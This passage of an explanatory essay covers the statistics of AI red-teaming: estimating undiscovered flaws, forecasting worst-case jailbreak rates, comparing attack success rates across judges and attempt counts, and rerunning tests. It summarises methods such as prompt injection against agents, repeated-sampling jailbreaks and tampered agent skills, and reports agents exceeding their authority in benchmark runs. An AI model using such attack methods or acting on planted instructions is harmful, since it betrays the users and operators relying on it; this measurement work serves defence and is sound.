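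The AutoPI paper cites a result from ASPIRE as evidence that the success rate hides what a defence leaves open. He and colleagues had added three published defences, one at a time, to agents in two sets of simulated workplaces. They counted each combination of harm, injection method and place as a separate vulnerability:

| Defence | Success rate, first set | Success rate, second set | Vulnerabilities found | Injection methods that worked |
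|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more vulnerabilities, and all six attack methods still worked against every defence. That last finding is weaker than it sounds because a method counts as working after a single success. A defence could stop most attacks of every kind and still leave the count at six. The other counts may partly reflect where the attacker happened to look. With Spotlighting, the attacker got the agents to misuse 58 action tools, six more than with no defence.

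### Learning from failures seen only once

Testers without a complete list of failures can still estimate what they missed by using the failures they saw only once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

Suppose the shop's testers send 1,000 independently written emails and sort the failures into 12 types. Six types occur several times and six occur once. To estimate the chance that the next email will reveal a new type, the Good-Turing method divides the number of types seen once by the number of emails, which gives 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

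To see why, suppose the testers pick one of the 1,000 emails at random. Six of the emails each revealed a type that no other email did, so the chance of picking one of those is exactly 6 in 1,000. The chance that the next email they send reveals a new type is almost the same, differing only because that email is compared with 1,000 others instead of 999.

The estimate is about how often new types will turn up, not how many there are. The missing 0.6% could be 60 types that each appear once in 10,000 emails, or 6,000 types that each appear once in a million.

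The estimate is also less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that, with 1,000 emails and 95% confidence, puts the estimate within only about 16 percentage points of the truth. The margin is so wide because the guarantee holds however common or rare the types are. Narrowing it to one point would take about 257,000 emails. A rougher calculation, which treats the six as an ordinary chance count, gives a range of about 0.2% to 1.3%.

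The estimate also depends on how the testers sort failures. If the 12 types occurred 40 times in all, a tester who counted every successful email as its own type would get an estimate of 4%.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The estimate was a useful indicator of the risk that a fuzzing campaign had missed a flaw it could have found, and an estimate from one campaign was fairly representative of others of similar length. Estimates made early in a campaign were distorted, because a fuzzer builds new inputs from those that revealed something new, so each discovery changes what it is likely to find next. The distortion fades as discoveries slow down. A human red team adapts in much the same way but makes far fewer attempts, so it may stop before the distortion has faded.

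Suppose the 1,000 emails in the example came from five campaigns of 200, and the testers in each campaign kept reusing whatever worked. Of the six types that occurred several times, four each appeared in only one campaign. Counting emails still gives a rate of 0.6%, or about 1.2 new types in the next 200 emails. But only the campaigns are independent of one another, so the same method should be applied to campaigns instead. Ten types appeared in just one campaign (these four and the six that occurred only once), so a sixth campaign should find about 10/5, or two, new types.

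Even if the test emails are independent, the 0.6% applies only to more emails from the same source. An attacker who guesses how the shop tests its agent will start with whatever the testers left out, and may succeed on the first try.

### A bound on what users will meet

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed using the same fraction to decide when software is ready for release. Their data come from members of the public who try the software first. They divide the number of defects that these users met exactly once by the total number of encounters, and treat the result as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect the trial did not reveal. The result tends to be too high because some of the defects met once are not especially rare and appeared only once by chance.

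This method improves on counting defects because it gives more weight to those that more people encounter. Ten faults in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Developers also do not need to know how the software works inside, since the encounters already reflect which parts people reach.

However, the bound holds only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated software with 20 equally common defects. With 25 encounters, the bound averaged 29.3% and the true chance was 27.7%, but the bound was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%. The bound is also zero whenever no defect appears exactly once. If the shop's 1,000 emails had produced no failures, the bound would be zero, whereas the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the harm rate.

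The assumptions suit some failures of AI systems. If the shop let 5,000 customers try its agent and automatically recorded every wrong order number, the bound would be a reasonable guide to how often later customers would encounter a new kind of mistake. The assumptions suit attacks badly, because the method needs a record of each encounter. Someone who gets a forbidden answer on purpose has no reason to report it, and a program that looks for such answers will miss some. The method also needs later users to behave like the earlier ones, but once somebody publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people may use a flaw that nobody encountered during the trial.

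The bound also applies only to the software as tested, and developers often change a model or its instructions afterwards. It treats all defects alike, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge, so a spelling mistake counts as much as a leaked address.

### Comparing two teams' findings

Two teams that test the same agent separately can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between their lists. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

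Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in the shop's agent, another finds 24, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives the same result, 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The teams found 42 different flaws between them, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

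The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard 95% range runs from about 42, which would mean the teams missed nothing, to about 75. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets four inspectors as the minimum for useful estimates in software inspections.

The shop also has to wait until the second team has finished before repairing the flaws the first team found. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a proposal to use this two-team method in computer security, and the alternative of planting flaws to see how many the testers find. If the shop's testers found 7 of 10 planted flaws and 42 real ones, they would again estimate 60 real flaws in total, assuming the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones.

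Someone must then decide which findings match. If one team reports that the agent follows instructions in attachments and the other reports that it follows instructions in PDF invoices, they may have found one flaw or two. Counting 8 matches would put the estimated total at 90, and counting 16 would put it at 45.

Shared habits cause a more serious error. If the agent had another 200 flaws that appeared only when customers wrote in Portuguese, and both teams wrote only in English, their counts would still be 30, 24 and 12, and they would still estimate 60 flaws. More generally, if both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

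Testers share habits. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports that participants in one red-teaming challenge used impersonation or a fictional scenario in 51% of their conversations, although another family of attacks had the highest success rate. Automated attackers can differ more. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same search program with two ways of choosing which attacks to pursue. On all four models tested, each version found some jailbreaks that the other missed.

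Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If the shop tells the second team to look where the first did not, the lists might share only three flaws, and the formula would give 240. If they share none, it gives no answer. Dividing the work can therefore help the teams find more flaws but make it harder to estimate how many are left.

AutoPI's results provide a check of the formula against a known total. AutoPI succeeded with 31 techniques, and its three rivals together succeeded with 28, including 25 of the same ones. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35, and the list of techniques contains 34. But every successful attack got its labels from that list, so the check could not have revealed a technique missing from it.

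Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture more thoroughly on a related problem. An AI agent's actions leave traces in several logs, each of which loses some records, and the aim is to count the actions missing from all of them. Theodoro knew the true count, so it was possible to see how often the method's 95% range contained it. These results come from simulated losses in three logs:

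| How the logs lost records | Ranges that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Independently, one record at a time | 95% |
| In blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56% |
| 10% more often for actions that one log could not show | 65% |
| 20% more often for such actions | 19% |

In the last case the ranges were barely wider than in the first, so an auditor would have had no warning. The ranges also depended on how records were matched, which matters for red teams because they have no exact identifier for a flaw. In one simulated workplace, the range contained the true count 95% of the time when Theodoro matched records by an exact identifier, but only 40% of the time when the records were matched by what the action did.

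Theodoro also showed that the method can work outside a simulation. On a live system that lost records because parts of it kept stopping and restarting, the range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded count as failures. This result depended on using a different kind of record, the final state of the files and accounts that the agent had changed. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. A red team would do the equivalent by comparing its list with something like customer complaints, rather than with the list of a second team trained in the same way.

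Even if 60 is right, the shop still does not know how safe the agent is. Someone who wants an undeserved refund needs only one of the 18 remaining flaws, and may have methods that neither team used.

### Forecasting the worst failure

A developer may care less about how many flaws remain than about how bad the worst one will be once millions of people use the system. Jones and colleagues developed a method to forecast this. It relies on a pattern in which, as the number of prompts grows, the highest probability that any one of them will produce a harmful answer usually rises in a regular way.

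Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, or 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, or 10^−4. Using ten times as many prompts shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Because Jones and colleagues used only the ten highest values, a few unusual prompts could change the result.

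The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast the highest probability of misuse, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Most of these forecasts relied on measuring how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. In a smaller experiment with whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. No forecast covered more than a thousand times as many prompts as the test it was based on. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion questions from users would need a forecast covering a million times as many prompts as the test.

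Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts to chatbots that the dataset marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

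Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts and the later ones at random from the same collection, so the method can fail even when its assumption about a common source holds. They attribute this to rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 900 prompts will contain none of them about 84% of the time, while 90,000 later prompts will contain about 18. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Angell and colleagues improved the estimate of each prompt's harm rate and report accurate forecasts for prompts outside their test set, but better estimates for the tested prompts cannot account for a kind of prompt missing from the test.

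Schwarzer and Niekum made the forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They retrained models so that the worst results on a large set of inputs would fall close to the line drawn from a small set. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of about 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training needs a large and varied set of inputs, so it probably helps least with kinds of input that nobody has thought to collect.

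Forecasts also become less reliable when attackers keep trying. An attacker can send the same request many times with small random changes until one version works. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that this raised the success rate against an undefended Llama model from 11% with one attempt to 89% with 100. The rate was still rising, but the curve the researchers fitted to predict further gains did not match the results they already had, and they drew no conclusion about what would happen beyond 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates for this kind of attack do not follow the fixed power law that earlier researchers had reported, at least in mid-sized open models. A developer who extended such a law from a short test could therefore misjudge how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts.

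## When two attack success rates can be compared

People who ask for an attack success rate usually want to compare it with another one. If 3% of attacks worked on the furniture shop's old agent and 1% work on the repaired one, the managers will conclude that the repair helped. If 10% work on a rival supplier's agent, they will keep the one they have. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that published rates often do not support conclusions like these. In a 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, they advised against most comparisons of these rates across time, settings or systems, and their later paper sets out when a comparison is sound.

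### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is also inferring how future patients will fare, and judging that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, rather than side effects or cost. For that inference, the 65% is useful only as an estimate of the survival rate among everyone who might receive the treatment.

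An attack success rate is an estimate too, but red teams often do not say what it estimates. To define this, a team has to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what conditions attackers work under. Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. In this model, success is decided by an ideal expert who applies the policy without mistakes. The judge and prompts in the actual test only approximate that expert and the attackers' goals.

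The shop could define success as any refund or disclosure that its written policy forbids, take the mix of goals from its fraud records, and assume the attacker is a stranger who may send up to 200 emails. The quantity to measure is then the probability that such an attacker succeeds at a goal drawn from that mix.

A sound comparison has to meet two requirements. First, it must make sense to compare the two quantities, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one fails this requirement. Second, each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is meant to measure, which they call measurement validity. A larger sample can't make up for failing either requirement, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

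### One answer against 392

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared two ways of making the open model Llama 2 13B Chat answer harmful requests. Their method left the requests unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The other method, GCG, added computer-optimised text to each request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

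Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures were produced differently. For GCG, Huang and colleagues spent 500 steps improving the added text and then took one answer per request. For their own method, they tried 49 settings and took eight answers with each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the request counted as a success if the judge found that answer harmful. So 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while 0.31 is the chance that a single answer is.

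Extra attempts alone can produce a gap that large. By the same calculation as for a clean result, K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
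| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

We cannot tell from these two figures whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 texts from its 500 steps worked.

They also checked whether the settings themselves mattered by taking 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the answers became more random. For example, suppose more randomness lowers the chance of success on one request from 60% to 55% and raises it on another from zero to 5%. The average stays the same, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts remains close to 100% for the first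 request and rises from zero to 92% for the second.

If repeated attempts raise the success rate this much, an elaborate jailbreak may add little. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request, and compared the results with a baseline of one attempt using the plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the baseline success rate was 0.31. The best jailbreak reached 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline with 50 answers to each plain request and got 0.83.

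The rerun used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable either, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 2.0, twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues had tried. A judge might mistake some of the resulting text for harmful answers.

In a later experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*) put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. None succeeded on a single attempt. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each request, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about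 42%. Repetition does get harmful answers out of this model, but the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

### Why one rate cannot be converted into another

The formula can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for 100, because real systems do not follow it closely. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

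The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. In the extreme case, an attack might always succeed on five goals in 100 and never on the other 95. Its success rate would be 5% with one attempt and still 5% with a thousand. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how probabilities vary. In that model, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved eventually shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is far slower than the simple formula implies. A developer who wants outsiders to compare its model at 100 attempts therefore has to test it with that many.

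Researchers also combine attempts in other ways. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as met only if every attempt succeeds, which is useful for measuring how dependable an attack is. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds and a 0.1% chance that all ten do. Researchers also use the same label for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which any version of an attack works, while another team uses it for the success rate of the single best version. If two versions each work on a different half of the goals, the Top-1 rate is 100% by Chu and colleagues' definition and 50% by the other team's.

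Reporting only the success rate of an attack's best version creates a similar problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 36 versions of one attack on three models. On every model, the best version scored far above the average. The best result shows what an attacker could achieve after finding that version, but a reader who sees only that result may mistake it for what the attack usually achieves.

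These choices can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 64% to 32%, but the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five answers, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. They also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

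### How two equally safe systems can score differently

Even with the same goals, attempts and counting rule, a judge's mistakes can make one system look safer than another. Let a be the true success rate, the share of attacks that an expert would call successful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average:

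observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first product is the successes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers truly break half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one system they get an observed rate of 46%, and for the other 60%. The judge's error rates must then look like this:

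| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, a | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 38% + 8% = 46% | 45% + 15% = 60% |

A buyer would choose System A, although the two systems are equally safe. Publishing the judge's accuracy would not help the buyer see this, because the accuracy is the same for both.

Judges can make more errors on one real system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same team's results, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

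The largest check of automated judges against human verdicts here is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which covers five attacks on four open models. People read 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437. The researchers then tried four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the judges did little better. One correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Voting among the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

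These accuracies are probably lower than the judges would achieve in ordinary use. The sample left out everything the original judge had considered safe, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The comparison between attacks is still worrying. One attack, which samples up to 10,000 answers and keeps any that the judge flags, appeared the most successful in one comparison but was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

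Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms much more damaging because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm, just as it is another chance for the attacker to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers for 39.5% of goals. An attack that never works would then have a measured success rate of nearly 40%, although checking the judge on single answers would show a false alarm rate of only 1%.

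### Correcting for the judge

If the two error rates are known, anyone can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both come to 0.5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have used since 1978. It estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of answers labelled by people, and widens the margin of error to allow for the size of that sample. With a judge as error-prone as the one for System B and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 labelled answers give a 95% range less than ten percentage points wide.

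The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the test answers as on the ones people labelled. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this assumption fails when the model or the attack changes, so a team comparing three attacks on two models may need six labelled samples, one for each combination. Labelling them takes a lot of reading, but it is the only way to tell whether a gap between two rates comes from the systems or from the judge.

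Correcting for a judge's errors doesn't help if the judge misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its false alarms. If it reports none, the result puts no limit on the true rate. The upper limits that the rule of three gives for a clean result also assume that the judge would have detected a failure.

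False alarms cause the opposite problem for a developer who wants to show that failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The observed rate would be 5.85% for a model exactly at the limit and 5% for a model that never failed. To tell them apart, the developer must know the judge's FPR very precisely. With the paper's method, that takes roughly 1,750 human-labelled harmless answers, and even then a model that never failed would pass only about half the time.

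A clean result at this limit needs 299 independent answers, and the developer would do better to have people read them. An automated judge is more useful when the limit is higher. In Feng and colleagues' main illustration, the limit is 25%, and adding 10,000 verdicts from a good enough judge to 100 human labels makes the test more likely to pass a safe model.

### "Harmful" prompts that broke no policy

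Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is misleading if the prompts don't match the attackers' goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts in 16 categories, each meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of these prompts, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts.

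Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. They then compared all ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated that policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

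Many of the ten prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate. Llama 3 answered that question by asking for more details, and it refused the only prompt that clearly broke the policy. Yet Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban.

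This audit is one team's judgment of ten prompts, and people often disagree about what is harmful. Its finding also applies to the team's own rerun, since some of the 0.83 must come from answers to harmless questions. However, the jailbreaks were tested on the same 160 prompts, so the inflated figures do not support the claim that jailbreaks do much better than repetition.

Comparing attack success rates across categories is risky even when every prompt is harmful. Nobody has made the prompts in different categories equally difficult, so a model might face easy prompts on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if the prompts come from real use, in the proportions users send them. The comparison then shows which kind of harm the system produces more readily in practice.

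### A repeatable number can measure the wrong thing

A judge that searches for refusal phrases always gives the same verdict on the same answer, which a human judge can't guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues used one to compare eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had the highest success rate, at 96.0%. The same attack's success rate was 62.7% when judged by a trained classifier and 2.7% when judged by a language model with detailed instructions, the lowest that model gave any of the eight attacks.

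When the researchers read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English. The phrase-matching judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they were of no use to an attacker. Rerunning that judge on the saved answers would give exactly 96.0% again. That figure accurately measures how often the models avoided certain phrases, but it is a poor measure of how often they helped.

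Nguyen and colleagues did not check their language-model judge against human labels, and they ran the full experiment only once, so the 2.7% may be wrong. The 31 translations cast doubt on the 96.0% whichever judge is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a team defines unsafe output as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, and different teams would get the same result on the same answers, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Social scientists call this consistency "reliability" and distinguish it from "validity", which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Rerunning a red-team test cannot reveal a bad definition, a judge that makes the same mistake every time, or prompts that ask for nothing harmful.

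### What a fair comparison needs

Chouldechova and colleagues do not ask every red team to meet these standards. Many red teams only look for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody expected, and need no success rate. But the shop needs a valid success rate to claim that this year's agent is safer than last year's.

For teams that make such claims, they recommend:

- defining what they want to measure, including the success criterion, the goals and the attackers' conditions
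- checking that the quantities they compare would support the claim if they knew them exactly
- choosing prompts that really would break the policy if a system complied
- reporting the judge's error rates for each system and each attack, and correcting for them where they differ

Nguyen and colleagues would add a baseline that gives the plain request as many attempts as the attack, and would report results at several numbers of attempts. Most of this has to be done before the test, or at least while the team still has its records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse, and they often could not tell from a paper or its code how its authors had calculated the rate.

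Developers' own reports are hard to compare for similar reasons. In June 2026 VentureBeat summarized what four developers had published about prompt injection, and a buyer could not have ranked the four from that information. Anthropic gave success rates for Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score against known attacks, Meta used a different set of 97 tasks, and Google published no figures.

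The same model can have very different attack success rates under different conditions. According to VentureBeat, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200 attempts.

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison because it gives attackers the same number of attempts against each model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same measure. The ranking still depends on whether the judge is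 equally accurate for each model and whether the attacks suit each model equally well.

Rates measured with different numbers of attempts can also support a conclusion if the extra attempts make that conclusion harder to reach. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while attackers with 15 attempts reached 2.0% of their goals against Opus 5. Extra attempts can only raise the share of goals reached, so Opus 5's rate for a single attempt should be no higher than 2.0%, which is still below Sol's. Huang and colleagues gave the extra attempts to the method that came out ahead, so this reasoning doesn't support their comparison.

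## Experiments that repeat the same red-team test

An attack success rate can change even when the testers change nothing. If 3% of attacks work on the furniture shop's agent this week, a rerun next week with the same agent, attacker and judge might give 1% or 6%. Until the testers know how much the rate varies between identical tests, they cannot tell whether a repair lowered it from 3% to 1%. Some researchers have rerun their own tests to measure this variation. Their results help test the common expectation that totals over many cases stay fairly steady while individual findings and results for small categories change from run to run.

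### Why the same test gives different results

At least five things can change between two runs, and testers can fix only some of them:

| What varies | What the tester can do | What the tester cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| The target chooses its words partly at random | Lower the temperature setting | Some randomness remains on models that a provider hosts |
| An automated attacker makes random choices | Fix the random seed, the number that determines those choices | The attacker still reacts to replies that differ |
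| The judge changes its mind | Save the answers and check them with a fixed program | Mistakes the program makes every time |
| Hardware and software round numbers differently | Run an open model on one machine with the same software | The servers behind a hosted model |
| The provider updates the model | Ask for a dated version | Safety filters that the provider changes without notice |

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the likeliest next word. One likely reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer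 may then differ too.

Fixing the attacker's seed does not guarantee the same result either. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran three simple automated attackers with the same seed against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. One attacker reported seven findings and the other two reported none, presumably because the seed did not control the agent's replies.

Changes by the provider are harder to notice. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe building a security-testing product in which a hosted model wrote attack prompts. Partway through the project, the model began refusing work it had done the week before. Nobody had changed the code, but the provider had changed its safety filter. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate could have concluded that the target had become safer, when the model had stopped writing attacks.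 Noumi and colleagues now recommend starting every campaign with a short set of checks whose results the testers already know.

### Different steps, same conclusions

Two customers told Noumi and colleagues that rescanning unchanged code with the same model version had produced a different number of findings. The researchers attribute this to ordinary sampling. During a scan, an agent makes many small decisions, such as which file to open next. If two runs make the same choice at each decision with probability at most κ, the probability that they match across all L decisions is at most κ^L. With κ at 99%, that limit is about 90% for 10 decisions, 37% for 100, and 0.7% for 500.

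Noumi and colleagues therefore advise replacing the model's decisions with fixed rules wherever possible, for example by having a program sort the files by type. They consider lowering the temperature much less useful, but their formula does not really support that ranking. Halving the number of decisions from 500 to 250 raises the limit from 0.7% to about 8%, and so does halving each decision's chance of differing from 1% to 0.5%. A rule does have the advantage of removing all the randomness from a decision, which a lower temperature may not do.

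Most testers need semantic repeatability, meaning that two runs reach the same conclusions, rather than exact repeatability, meaning that they match step for step. To measure semantic repeatability, Noumi and colleagues divide the number of findings that both runs reported by the number that at least one reported. If two campaigns against the shop's agent each report eight flaws, and six are on both lists, the runs agree on 6 of 10 flaws, or 60%. This measure, like capture-recapture, requires somebody to decide which findings match.

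The 400-run study is an extreme example of the difference. Its target was a computer with three vulnerable services. GPT-4o-mini, which took 98 routes in 100 runs, broke into all three services in 56 runs and followed a different sequence of stages in each of the 56. The study compared only broad stages, such as scanning the machine or attacking the web service, so comparing individual commands would have found at least as much variety. A client who wanted to know whether an attacker could break into all three services would have got the same answer from any of those 56 runs, but a different answer from the other 44, in which GPT-4o-mini broke into two services (38 runs) or only one (six runs).

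### Steady totals and unsteady parts

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that load "skills", packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of task. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers had tampered with the skill or the files around it. In each of 155 cases, a program checked the agent's files and records for one specific unsafe action.

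To see how much the results varied, Jin and colleagues ran 60 of the cases three times on OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.4. They took ten cases from each of six areas of risk, and counted these successful attacks:

| Area of risk | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding the agent's authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
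| Corrupting or leaking output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
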